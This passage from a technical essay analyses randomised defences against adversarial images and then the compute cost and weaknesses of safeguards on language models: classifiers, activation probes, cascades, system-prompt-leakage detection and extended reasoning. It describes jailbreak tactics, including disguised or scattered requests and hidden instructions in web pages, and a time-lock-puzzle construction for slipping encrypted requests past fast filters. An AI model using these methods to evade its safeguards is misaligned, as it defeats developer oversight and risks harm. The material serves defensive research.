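Suppose the attacker can fool each of two networks on half the images, and P is 0.2. The difference in risk is zero, which is less than P, so an even split lowers the risk from 0.5 to ½ (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2) = 0.4. If the risks are instead 0.4 and 0.7, with the same P, the difference of 0.3 is larger than P. An even split then has a risk of 0.45, which is worse than using the first network alone.

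P can't exceed the smaller of the two risks, so mixing never helps if one network's risk is more than twice the other's. The mixtures of Pinot and colleagues came close to this limit. The attacker could fool their second network on practically every image, while the single ResNet-20 in the table had a risk of 0.54. Mixing would have helped only if P exceeded 0.46. This would require that, for about 84% of the images on which the attacker could fool the first network, no single change could fool both.

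If M networks have risks η₁ to η_M, sorted from lowest to highest, drawing one at random cannot bring the risk below the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, …, η_M/M, whatever the probabilities. Four networks with a risk of 0.5 each could therefore reach 0.125 at best, and only if no single change to an input ever fools two of them.

### Random choice or a vote

Choosing a network at random can never give a higher risk than that of the worst network, but a deterministic ensemble that averages the networks' scores can. Suppose the attacker can fool each of two networks on a different half of the images, and the fooled network is always far more confident than the other. The fooled network then determines the average's prediction, so the attacker can fool the ensemble on every image. A random choice between the two networks would have a risk of 0.5.

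With two classes, however, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the random choice. Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved this in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. The deterministic classifier answers "yes" whenever the probability that a randomly chosen network answers "yes" is at least some threshold.

If the right answer for an image is "yes" and the lowest value to which the attacker can push v is v₀, the random choice fails with probability 1 − v₀. The threshold rule fails if t is above v₀, which is true for a share 1 − v₀ of all thresholds between 0 and 1. The same reasoning works for "no". The risk of the random choice is therefore the average risk of all the threshold rules, so at least one threshold rule is at least as good as the random choice.

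This doesn't contradict the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, because their game penalises the attacker for every changed image. The threshold rule also requires the device to run all M networks to calculate v, so the better deterministic classifier is a vote with a well-chosen threshold. In a two-class task, the random choice saves computation but can't protect better than the best such vote.

The comparison changes when there are more classes. Suppose an attacker can make any two of three images, a cat, a dog and a fox, identical, but can't make all three identical. Each pair then has a shared picture, to which a deterministic classifier gives a single label. That label is wrong for at least one image in the pair, so at most one of the three images can be safe, and the risk is at least two thirds.

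Two networks can do better if they give different labels at every meeting point. Suppose the first answers "cat" where cat meets dog, "dog" where dog meets fox, and "fox" where fox meets cat, while the second gives the other label each time. The attacker can fool either network on all three images but cannot fool both with one change. Both risks are 1, P is 1, and an even split has a risk of ½. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025), Heredia and Sammut use graph theory to show that randomisation can significantly lower the best achievable risk when there are more than two classes. How much this helps in practice depends on how often three real photographs meet in pairs like this.

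A vendor can replace a random classifier with a deterministic one by fixing t random draws and taking a majority vote over them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that this vote nearly matches the random classifier if t is on the order of log |A|, where A is the set of changes the attacker can make. The vote has to hold up against every change in A at once, but each extra draw reduces the chance of an unlucky majority by a constant factor, so t grows only with the logarithm of |A|.

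For CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 colour values has up to 17 possible settings. The natural logarithm of 17³⁰⁷² is about 8,700, so the proof requires thousands of passes per image. Fewer may be enough in practice, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

Theorems with smaller numbers depend on stronger assumptions. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that the failure rate of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of networks if they fail independently, and it proves similar bounds for correlated networks. The argument starts from an attack on the best single network, but an attacker who targets the whole vote looks for images on which the networks fail together.

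### What a working random-choice ensemble costs

Dbouk and Shanbhag used their theory to design a better training method, BARRE. It trains the first network with ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and learns from images crafted to fool the whole ensemble so far, including the new network. The new network therefore keeps some robustness of its own, which the second network of Pinot and colleagues lacked. BARRE also recalculates the best probabilities for drawing each network during training.

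The table compares BARRE with MRBoost, a method that trains networks to combine their scores. Both use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the attacks use ARC.

| Networks stored | Combined scores: robust accuracy | Combined scores: operations | Random choice: robust accuracy | Random choice: operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7% | 1.1 billion | 48.7% | 1.1 billion |
| 2 | 50.7% | 2.2 billion | 50.5% | 1.1 billion |
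| 3 | 52.2% | 3.3 billion | 51.6% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | 52.2% | 4.4 billion | 52.1% | 1.1 billion |

Choosing one of four networks at random matches combining the scores of all four, with a quarter of the computation. The results are equally close for ResNet-20 and MobileNetV1. The random choice is slightly less accurate on ordinary images, at 83.5% compared with 85.1% for the combined scores, but both are better than the single network's 81.0%.

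Four ResNet-18 networks, however, add only 3.4 percentage points over a single network and take up about 180 MB instead of 45 MB. If the second network is as robust as the first, the two-network result implies a P of only about 3.6%, so for nearly all images on which both networks can be fooled, a single change fools both. Training four networks in sequence also takes roughly 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 times as much computation as training one, because an attack on m networks needs gradients through all of them.

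Simpler methods achieve much of the same robustness. Four networks that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained separately, with different starting weights, reached 51.4% robust accuracy under random choice. In their 2022 paper, a single adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 51.7%, which suggests that differences in training and attacks matter about as much as the ensemble. The best ResNet-18 in RobustBench, trained with generated images, reaches 58.5%. A vendor should therefore improve the training of one network before storing four.

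A stronger attack may still lower the BARRE figures. According to *Lattice Climber Attack* (Heredia, 2025), an attack on a mixture should find a successful change to the input whenever one exists, and should keep going while it could fool another network in the mixture. Earlier attacks, including ARC, lack at least one of these properties. The paper's new attack provably has both for linear classifiers with two classes, but there is no such proof for deep networks.

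### Attackers who try again

Robust accuracy normally counts one attempt per image. If a device draws new randomness each time, an attacker can submit the same image again and hope for a different answer. Lucas and colleagues call this the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. If the device gives the right answer with probability p each time, it gives the right answer N times in a row with probability

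p^N

If a randomised defence classifies an image correctly 90% of the time, the probability that it does so on ten independent attempts in a row is 0.35. Even at 99%, the chance of at least one wrong answer exceeds one half after 69 attempts. The attacker needs only the chance to resubmit the image, with no gradient or knowledge of the network. A deterministic classifier that is right about 90% of images is still right about the same 90% however many times they are resubmitted.

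Lucas and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect randomised smoothing. They ran a network on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the answers into votes of different sizes. Larger votes vary less, so they lose accuracy more slowly as attempts increase. But after enough attempts, the randomised version became less robust than a version with fixed noise, even with the usual 100 copies per vote.

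Repeated attempts remove the whole advantage of a random-choice ensemble. The attacker can prepare one image for each stored network and resubmit them until the device picks the matching network. An image is then safe only if the attacker can't fool any of the networks, so the risk is at least that of the most vulnerable network alone. In the earlier example of two networks with risks of 0.5 and P = 0.2, mixing lowered the risk to 0.4 for one attempt. With unlimited attempts, the risk rises to between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on how many images are vulnerable for only one of the networks.

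Some systems process the same object many times, which gives the attacker extra attempts. A camera that records 30 frames per second captures a road sign 60 times in two seconds. If each frame gets a fresh draw and one wrong answer is enough to make the car brake, an image with p = 0.9 almost certainly succeeds. If the car instead acts on the majority answer across the frames, it gets the benefit of a vote without additional passes, because it would have processed those frames anyway.

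A service can limit attempts, for example by locking an account after three failures. It can also derive the random draw from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same answer, but an attacker can get a new draw by changing a single pixel by one step.

Randomness does have one clear advantage when the attacker gets a single attempt. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), Pinot, Meunier and colleagues prove a guarantee for a device that adds Gaussian noise to the image once and runs the network once. If the attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most δ, average accuracy falls by at most

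2Φ(δ / 2σ) − 1

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the same function as in the certificate for randomised smoothing. If σ equals δ, accuracy can fall by at most 38 percentage points, and if σ is twice δ, by at most 20. On CIFAR-10, they report networks with more than 82% accuracy on ordinary images and a guaranteed 45% against changes of size 0.5.

This guarantee has practically no overhead, whereas a certificate from randomised smoothing needs thousands of passes. But the guarantee covers only the average over images and noise. A particular image might be classified correctly with probability 0.6, and the probability of it being classified correctly in all five of five attempts would then be only 0.08. Randomised smoothing uses its extra passes to turn such a probability into one stable answer.

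### Removing the randomness from a defence

If a defence works because attackers can't predict its noise, it should stop working when the noise is fixed. Lucas and colleagues tested this by resetting the random seed before every prediction, so each defence used the same noise for every image. They then attacked the random and fixed versions with the same standard method.

With randomised smoothing, the random and deterministic versions had the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five noisy copies. The second defence, which adds noise to an image and then moves the image towards what the network has learned about ordinary pictures, also gave nearly identical results for both versions. The protection in both cases came from averaging over noisy copies or cleaning the image, rather than from unpredictable random draws.

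DiffPure lost more robust accuracy when its noise was fixed. It scored 67% with one fixed noise pattern, about three quarters of the 88% it reached with fresh noise. Alternating between two patterns raised the score to 83%, and alternating among three was enough to match fresh noise.

The other quarter may not be real protection. Changing noise interferes with gradient-based attacks, and Yeh and colleagues found much lower figures for DiffPure in later tests with more accurate gradients. Part of the 21-point difference could therefore come from a weak attack on the random version. But an attacker who knows the single pattern in advance has an easier target, so some real loss of protection is plausible.

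Fixing the seed barely reduces the running time of these defences, because smoothing still runs all its passes and DiffPure still runs all its steps.

A fixed and known seed also invalidates the certificate of randomised smoothing, which treats the votes as a random sample of all possible noise. An attacker who knows the 100 noise patterns can look for a change that works on those patterns in particular, and the votes then no longer represent noise in general. Lucas and colleagues found it surprising that their attack did no better with this knowledge, though a stronger attack might do better.

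Deterministic defences are easier to test because each input needs only one evaluation, so a tester can exhaustively search a small region around an image. Lucas and colleagues choose up to six directions in which to change the image and check a grid of points along them. With nine values per direction, six directions require up to 531,441 evaluations per image.

They tried the grid search on k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer and that other researchers had already broken. Of the images for which any of their methods found an adversarial example within these regions, a single run of a gradient attack succeeded on 92% with the undefended network but only 63% with the defended one. The grid search succeeded on 95% with the defended network. The defence hid adversarial examples from gradients without removing them. This would be much harder to detect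 if every answer were random.

### One draw for each device

Fixing the random draw for each installation avoids the repeated-query problem, because a device always gives the same answer to the same image. An attacker who wants another draw has to find another device.

The disadvantage of a fixed draw is that an image that fools the device once will fool it every time until the vendor changes the draw. An owner whose face the gate doesn't recognise also can't rely on a new draw when trying again. More importantly, an attacker can study the device and design an image for its particular network.

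Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, derive a minimum for the number of queries such a study takes. They assume an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the training method but not the random draw. Let s be the largest share of possible networks against which any one plan for changing images does at least half as well as an attack with full knowledge. An attacker who may fail with probability κ then needs at least

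log₂((1 − κ) / s)

yes-or-no queries. The logarithm arises because q such answers can lead the attacker to at most 2^q different plans.

If every plan worked against only one copy in a million, the minimum would be about 20 queries for κ = 0.01. That is weak protection, although an attacker could need many more. If one plan works against nearly all copies, as seems likely for the L-BFGS images in the 2019 experiment, the minimum is zero. Głuch and Urbanke proved that a method that gives each point the label of its nearest training example is much better protected. On an artificial task, the attacker needed a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. They suspect that neural networks are far less secure against such attacks.

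The next table compares four arrangements using the ResNet-18 results. In the population, each device stores one of the four BARRE networks, and each network's share of devices equals the probability that the random-choice ensemble would pick it. The population's figures, and those for unlimited attempts, follow from the definitions, not from separate tests.

| Arrangement | Computation per image | Memory for weights | Robust accuracy, one attempt | Robust accuracy, unlimited attempts on one device |
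|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 1× | 1× | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Combined scores of four networks | 4× | 4× | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Random choice among four networks | 1× | 4× | 52.1% | at most 48.7% |
| Population, one of the four on each device | 1× | 1× | 52.1% on average | probably at most 48.7% |

Against a single attempt, the population protects as well as the random-choice ensemble, because an attacker who doesn't know which network a device holds faces the same odds as one who doesn't know which network a device will pick. The population needs only a quarter of the memory.

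The population also does at least as well as a random-choice ensemble when the attacker has unlimited attempts. The attacker must fool the one network on the device, but can defeat the ensemble by fooling any of its four networks. For the two networks with risks of 0.5 and P = 0.2, the population's risk would be 0.5 and the ensemble's would be between 0.5 and 0.8.

The random-choice ensemble is better in one situation, when an attacker can read all the weights on a device but gets only one attempt. The ensemble then keeps its 52.1%, while a device from the population has only the robustness of its own network. This could apply if a stolen gate controller revealed the software of all the others. On a phone, an attacker who can extract the weights can usually also make unlimited attempts.

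Potdevin and colleagues proposed devices that store noisy copies of one network. The table leaves them out because the accuracy figures for those copies come from attacks on the undefended network.

### How much extra work the attacker has to do

When an attacker averages gradients over random noise, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. With a stored set of M networks, the attacker can compute the exact average without sampling, using one gradient from each network. A 40-step attack on four networks takes 160 gradient computations, compared with 40 for a single network, which is trivial for one image on a graphics card.

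In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), Sharad, Marson and colleagues tested how well such extra work protects a network. They attacked three defences with methods that accounted for both the noise and any non-differentiable steps, and all three failed. More randomness forced the attacks to use more steps or larger changes but didn't stop them. The researchers conclude that this could still help where an attacker has to produce the image in real time or can change it only slightly.

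The first of the three defences runs the network on 30 random crops of the image and averages the answers. The second runs it on 10,000 random points around the image and takes a vote. The third, which Sharad and colleagues designed, adds random noise to each pixel, smooths the image and runs the network once. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet under attacks designed without considering the defence. The ranges for random crops are adapted from the original paper on that defence, so the comparison is rough.

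| Defence | Passes per image | Single-step attack | Carlini-Wagner (ℓ2) attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 30 | 45–65% | 40–65% |
| Vote over nearby points | 10,000 | 34.7% | 79% |
| Noise and smoothing | 1 | 53.4% | 70% |

Ten thousand passes gained 9 percentage points against one attack and lost 19 against the other. None of the three versions withstood an attacker who knew the defence, so the overhead is easy to justify only for the version with one pass.

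### Switching precision at random

A defence can make random choices without storing several sets of weights. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses one network and rounds its weights and intermediate values to a randomly chosen number of bits for each image. The rounding errors differ between precisions, so the network behaves slightly differently at each one. The device stores the weights once, at the highest precision, along with a small set of scaling values for each precision.

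Choosing a network's precision at random can take less computation than running the network it protects. The work of multiplying two b-bit numbers grows roughly with b². If a device chooses among 4, 6 and 8 bits with equal probability, the average work is (16 + 36 + 64) / 3 ≈ 39 units, compared with 64 for a network that always uses 8 bits, so the overhead factor is about 0.6. But for a vendor who could have shipped a 4-bit network, the baseline is 16 units and the factor is about 2.4.

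The saving also depends on the chip. Many processors handle only a few precisions efficiently and run a 6-bit calculation as an 8-bit one. Fu and colleagues therefore designed a new chip, for which they report up to 7.58 times better energy efficiency than earlier chips with adjustable precision. A vendor can't add this chip to existing devices through a software update, and the network also needs special adversarial training. With both in place, the device can switch to lower precisions when its battery runs low or an attack is unlikely.

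Fu and colleagues report robust accuracy up to 24.48 percentage points higher. They attribute this to attacks made at one precision transferring poorly to the others. ARC showed that poor transfer isn't enough when an attack looks for changes that fool several networks at once. Dbouk and Shanbhag also mention that adaptive attacks broke an earlier ensemble that relied on very coarse rounding to make its members different.

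As with any ensemble that chooses a member at random, an attacker who knows the list of precisions can run the network at each one and search for a single change to the image that works at most of them. If the attacker can resubmit images, the change needs to work at only one precision. Fu and colleagues found that networks trained and attacked at the same low precision were notably less robust.

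## The cost of safeguards on deployed language models

The defences described so far protect networks that give each image a single label. A large language model writes whole answers, usually on a company's own servers. Attackers mostly want it to write something its developer has trained it to refuse, and a prompt that achieves this is called a jailbreak. The company pays for the computation on every token the model reads or writes, so a safeguard that adds 10% to that computation adds about 10% to the cost of serving each user.

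Companies can add four kinds of safeguard without changing the model's weights. A separate classifier is a language model, usually smaller than the guarded one, that reads the prompt and the answer and scores how harmful they are. A probe is a short formula that calculates this score from values the guarded model has already computed. A cascade runs a check that needs little compute on all traffic, and a check that needs more only on what the first one flags. In a vote, the guarded model answers several altered copies of the prompt, and the system complies or refuses according to the majority.

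| Safeguard | Extra work as the guarded model grows | Extra work as the prompt grows | Extra work as the answer grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier of fixed size | unchanged | in proportion | in proportion |
| Probe | grows much more slowly than the model | in proportion | in proportion |
| Cascade from a probe to a classifier | almost unchanged | in proportion, on average | in proportion, on average |
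| Vote among k copies | in proportion | in proportion | in proportion, unless the extra copies stop early |

None of the four safeguards meets an additive bound on long conversations, because each does some work for every token. The model's own work also grows with the conversation, so the overhead factor stays bounded in every row. The vote would be the hardest to sustain for a company that keeps releasing larger models, because the extra work it requires grows as fast as the model's own.

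### A classifier on prompts and answers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built two classifiers to guard Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They listed permitted and forbidden topics in plain language, used a language model to generate example conversations from the list, and trained a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the examples. One classifier checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as Sonnet writes it and can stop it at any token.

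In automated tests with jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons, the model with classifiers blocked 95% of attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. A version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, so false refusals can rise quickly as the list of forbidden topics grows.

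Sharma and colleagues estimated from token counts and prices that the two classifiers added about 24% to the cost of an average exchange. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the model read an average of 19,323 tokens and wrote 607. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, and Claude 3.5 Haiku cost $0.80 per million read. At those prices, an average exchange cost 6.7 cents without the classifiers, which added 1.6 cents.

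Almost all of the 1.6 cents went on reading the prompt. If the prompt and the answer were both 500 tokens long, the overhead would be 9%. A one-line question with a very long answer would bring it down to about 5%, and a very long prompt with a short answer would raise it to 27%. Because the percentage depends so heavily on what users send, a company with different traffic can't assume that Anthropic's figure applies to it.

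The study's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype, which paid testers attacked for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. But the prototype's classifiers were as large as the model they guarded, which by the same calculation would add about 89% to the cost, and they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The study tested the cheaper classifiers only against automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

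A company can keep the time and memory a classifier uses fixed while its language models grow, but this may weaken protection. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones consistently caught more attacks.

### A probe that reuses the model's own work

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the lists from all the layers into one long list, ψ, and trained a probe on it:

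probability of harm = σ(W · ψ + b)

W holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The model has to compute ψ anyway, so the probe adds only a multiplication and an addition per activation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. The model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe adds roughly 0.0007% to its computation. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token.

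Training a probe is harder than running it. Each label covers a whole conversation, but the probe must score every token so that the program can stop an answer partway through. If two conversations start with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token could not trigger a refusal. During deployment, the program keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number however long the conversation gets.

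The probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack programmes. It did almost as well as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone, because they tended to miss different attacks. But the attackers in this dataset had never faced the probe, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform against an adaptive attack. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did.

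A company can use a probe only if it has access to the model's activations. It also has to train a new probe for each model, because a probe's weights apply to only one model's activations. A separate classifier can guard any model, including one the company rents from someone else.

### Calling the expensive check only when needed

Attackers could get past the two 2025 classifiers by scattering a request across a long prompt, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This took 50% more computation than the pair, so they looked for a way to run it on less of the traffic.

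If the first check costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first flags a share f of the traffic, the average cost is

c₁ + f · c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade, a small classifier that used a third as much compute as the second one checked every exchange and flagged about 10% of them. The average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second classifier on everything, and the first check used more than three quarters of it. The final system uses a probe as the first check, which takes almost no compute, and flags 5.5% of exchanges. This reduces the average to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving they report.

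The table compares the four systems. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction in at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Queries by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
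| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade from a probe to a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% figure is relative to the older safeguard's cost, not the model's. If the older safeguard added about 24% to the model's cost, the new one adds about 0.8%. Anthropic gives a figure of roughly 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4, but the tests used the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet cost a fifth as much per token, so the same safeguard could add as much as 5% to its cost. A direct estimate is lower, at 1.6%, based on running Haiku 4.5, at $1 per million tokens read, on 5.5% of the exchanges in the 2025 sample. Both estimates for Sonnet are well within the 10% limit that older security software had to meet.

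On Sonnet 4.5, an attacker who sent only suspicious prompts would add at most about a third to the cost of those exchanges.

Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 study's sample of 5,000 conversations. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. Two of the systems that use more computation refused slightly less than the final one. A rate of 0.05% is low, at one exchange in 2,000, but a service with 100 million exchanges a day would refuse 50,000 of them.

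Testers found too few jailbreaks to rank the systems with confidence. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The large cut in computation probably did not weaken the protection much, but there is little evidence that the protection became stronger. Skilled testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

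Attackers also get worse answers when they disguise a request. Two jailbreaks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. A safeguard that forces attackers to disguise their requests therefore makes the answers less useful to them, even when it fails to block the requests.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first tier checks for a dangerous topic, such as biology, rather than signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter escalates a biology student's homework as readily as an attack, so the compute it adds depends on how many users ask about biology.

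### Checking a series of prompts

Some attacks become visible only over several prompts. Businesses that build products on a language model usually give it hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and an attacker may try to extract them through a series of innocent-looking questions. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) developed a defence against this, AdvGuard, in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*.

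AdvGuard first scores each prompt by itself with a small classifier. It then finds the most similar earlier prompt in the session and links the two if they are similar enough. Ordinary users mostly produce scattered prompts and small groups of linked prompts, whereas an attacker who keeps rewording one request produces a single large group. A statistical test picks out unusually large groups, and a small neural network decides from the pattern of links whether to block the session.

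A defence that stores every past query does not have constant overhead, and Nayan and colleagues found that comparing each prompt with the full history took too much computation. AdvGuard therefore keeps only the 20 most suspicious groups and clears its records at intervals, such as every 24 hours. Its latency stayed level over 1,000 queries, but it remains vulnerable to a patient attacker who spreads questions over several days or accounts.

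AdvGuard took 33 milliseconds per query on average and 99 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Users wait for this check before the model starts to answer, but the delay doesn't depend on the model's size or the answer's length. If an answer takes five seconds, the average check adds 0.7% to that time.

The loss of throughput is larger. AdvGuard handled 21.9 queries per second, compared with 35 to 39 for two simpler guards, Meta's PromptGuard and Protect AI's LLM Guard. A company would need 60 to 80% more hardware to run AdvGuard than to run either of these, though the extra hardware would cost little compared with the language model. AdvGuard is also much better at detecting some attacks. It caught at least 94% of the queries from one automated attack, compared with about 71% for LLM Guard and about 35% for PromptGuard.

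False alarms are likely to cost a company more than delay or hardware, because customers will tolerate a 33-millisecond delay more readily than frequent refusals. In the main tests AdvGuard flagged up to 3.4% of harmless prompts, or about one in 30, which is 68 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system. The comparison is rough because Nayan and colleagues used public datasets and Anthropic used real traffic.

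### Voting over altered prompts

The voting that gives image classifiers a certificate in randomised smoothing is harder to apply to text. A little noise leaves a picture recognisable, but changing a few words can change what a prompt asks for. Two good answers are also rarely identical, so a defence can't return the most common one. It can instead run the model on several altered copies of the prompt, check whether the model complied or refused each time, and follow the majority. This works if a jailbreak depends on its exact wording and so fails on most of the copies.

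For the average exchange in Sharma and colleagues' sample, ten full answers would cost 67 cents instead of 6.7. The program could stop nine of the copies after 20 tokens, when a refusal is usually obvious. With prompts this long, each shortened copy still costs 87% as much as a full answer, so the overhead factor only falls from 10 to 8.8. With a 100-token prompt and a 600-token answer, a shortened copy costs 6% as much as a full one, and the factor is about 1.6. Stopping early is also risky, since an answer can start harmlessly and turn harmful later.

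A company could run the model on a single paraphrase of the prompt instead. But *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing made ordinary answers worse. Attackers may also find a prompt whose paraphrase is a working jailbreak. Since a probe adds almost no time or memory, a vote would have to protect far better than a probe to justify its overhead.

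### Longer reasoning as a defence

Some language models write out intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether longer reasoning makes such models harder to attack. They used two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and varied how long each reasoned. They did not train the models against the attacks.

In one test, the prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model was told to ignore. The attacker controlled the passage and tried, for example, to make the model answer 42 whatever the problem was. For an attack of any given strength, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It fell similarly when the researchers hid instructions in web pages that the model had to read. In a few settings the success rate rose before it fell, probably because the model needed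 some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

Longer reasoning helped much less when the rule was ambiguous, because reasoning helps a model apply a rule but doesn't fill gaps in it. Attackers could reword a request for dangerous information until answering it no longer clearly broke the policy. They then succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed 11.0 attempts on average for each success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so the benefit did not grow steadily. Each average is based on only 20 successful prompts.

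Extra reasoning costs far more than a cascade. The company pays the same rate for reasoning tokens as for answer tokens, so adding 5,000 of them would more than double the cost of the average exchange in Sharma and colleagues' sample. The user also waits longer, because the model produces the tokens one after another. But longer reasoning improves ordinary answers too, so a company that already pays for it for that reason gets the added protection at no extra cost.

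The compute used varies by design, because it depends on how long the model reasons. A company can cap the number of tokens, but the model may also stop too soon. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so made other attacks on it more effective, though o1-preview was less affected. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

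Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, later found that smaller open models also became more robust when forced to reason for longer, but only if attackers couldn't read the reasoning. When attackers could, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because each extra token is another chance to reveal something harmful. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 per token, the probability of revealing something harmful is about 10% over 1,000 tokens and 63% over 10,000. Wu and Xiang add that hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, because attackers can sometimes extract it or exploit the tools a model uses while reasoning.

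A second reply, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), mainly finds that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already robust. It attributes this to how closely the attacked input resembles the training data. A model with adversarial training has seen similar inputs and can apply its instructions to them, while a model without it gains little from more reasoning time. On this account, longer reasoning uses compute on top of the one-off compute for robust training and can't replace that training.

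### Why a cheap filter can't catch everything

All the low-overhead safeguards rely on a check that uses much less computation than the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The standard version asks for

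r^(2^t) mod n

To solve the puzzle, a computer starts with r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. The number n is the product of two large primes. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the t squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help.

The attacker picks t so that the model has time to solve the puzzle but the filter doesn't. The attacker then encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The encrypted request looks like random numbers. Programs that generate text need random numbers to choose between possible words, so the attacker can use the encrypted request to generate an innocent-looking prompt. A fast filter can't distinguish this prompt from any other generated prompt. But a model built to decode it would recover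 the encrypted request, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out.

For the theorem not to apply, a prompt filter would have to run for about as long as the model, so its running time would have to grow with the model's. This would roughly double the time before the user gets a complete answer. A filter with a fixed running time can meet an additive bound for models of every size, but it can't be guaranteed to catch every harmful prompt for all of them.

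The theorem proves only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, and ordinary models have no built-in decoder of this kind. But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a practical follow-up in which researchers used the same gap in computing power, with a much simpler method, to get past the filters on several commercial chatbots. The gap is therefore a real weakness, but the magazine's conclusion that every filter-based system will always have holes goes further than the theorem, which is about specially constructed models.

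The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. A large quantum computer could break the standard puzzle, though newer versions use problems that it may not be able to solve. Ball and colleagues prove two more theorems that hold even against filters slower than the model, but these require the model to share a secret with the attacker or to publish an encryption key.

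The theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not apply to a probe. A probe does a tiny fraction of the model's computation, but it reads values that the model produces while processing the request, possibly after the model has decoded it. The probe is not guaranteed to detect the decoded request, but its access to these values is a good theoretical reason to prefer it to a small separate classifier, in addition to its lower overhead.

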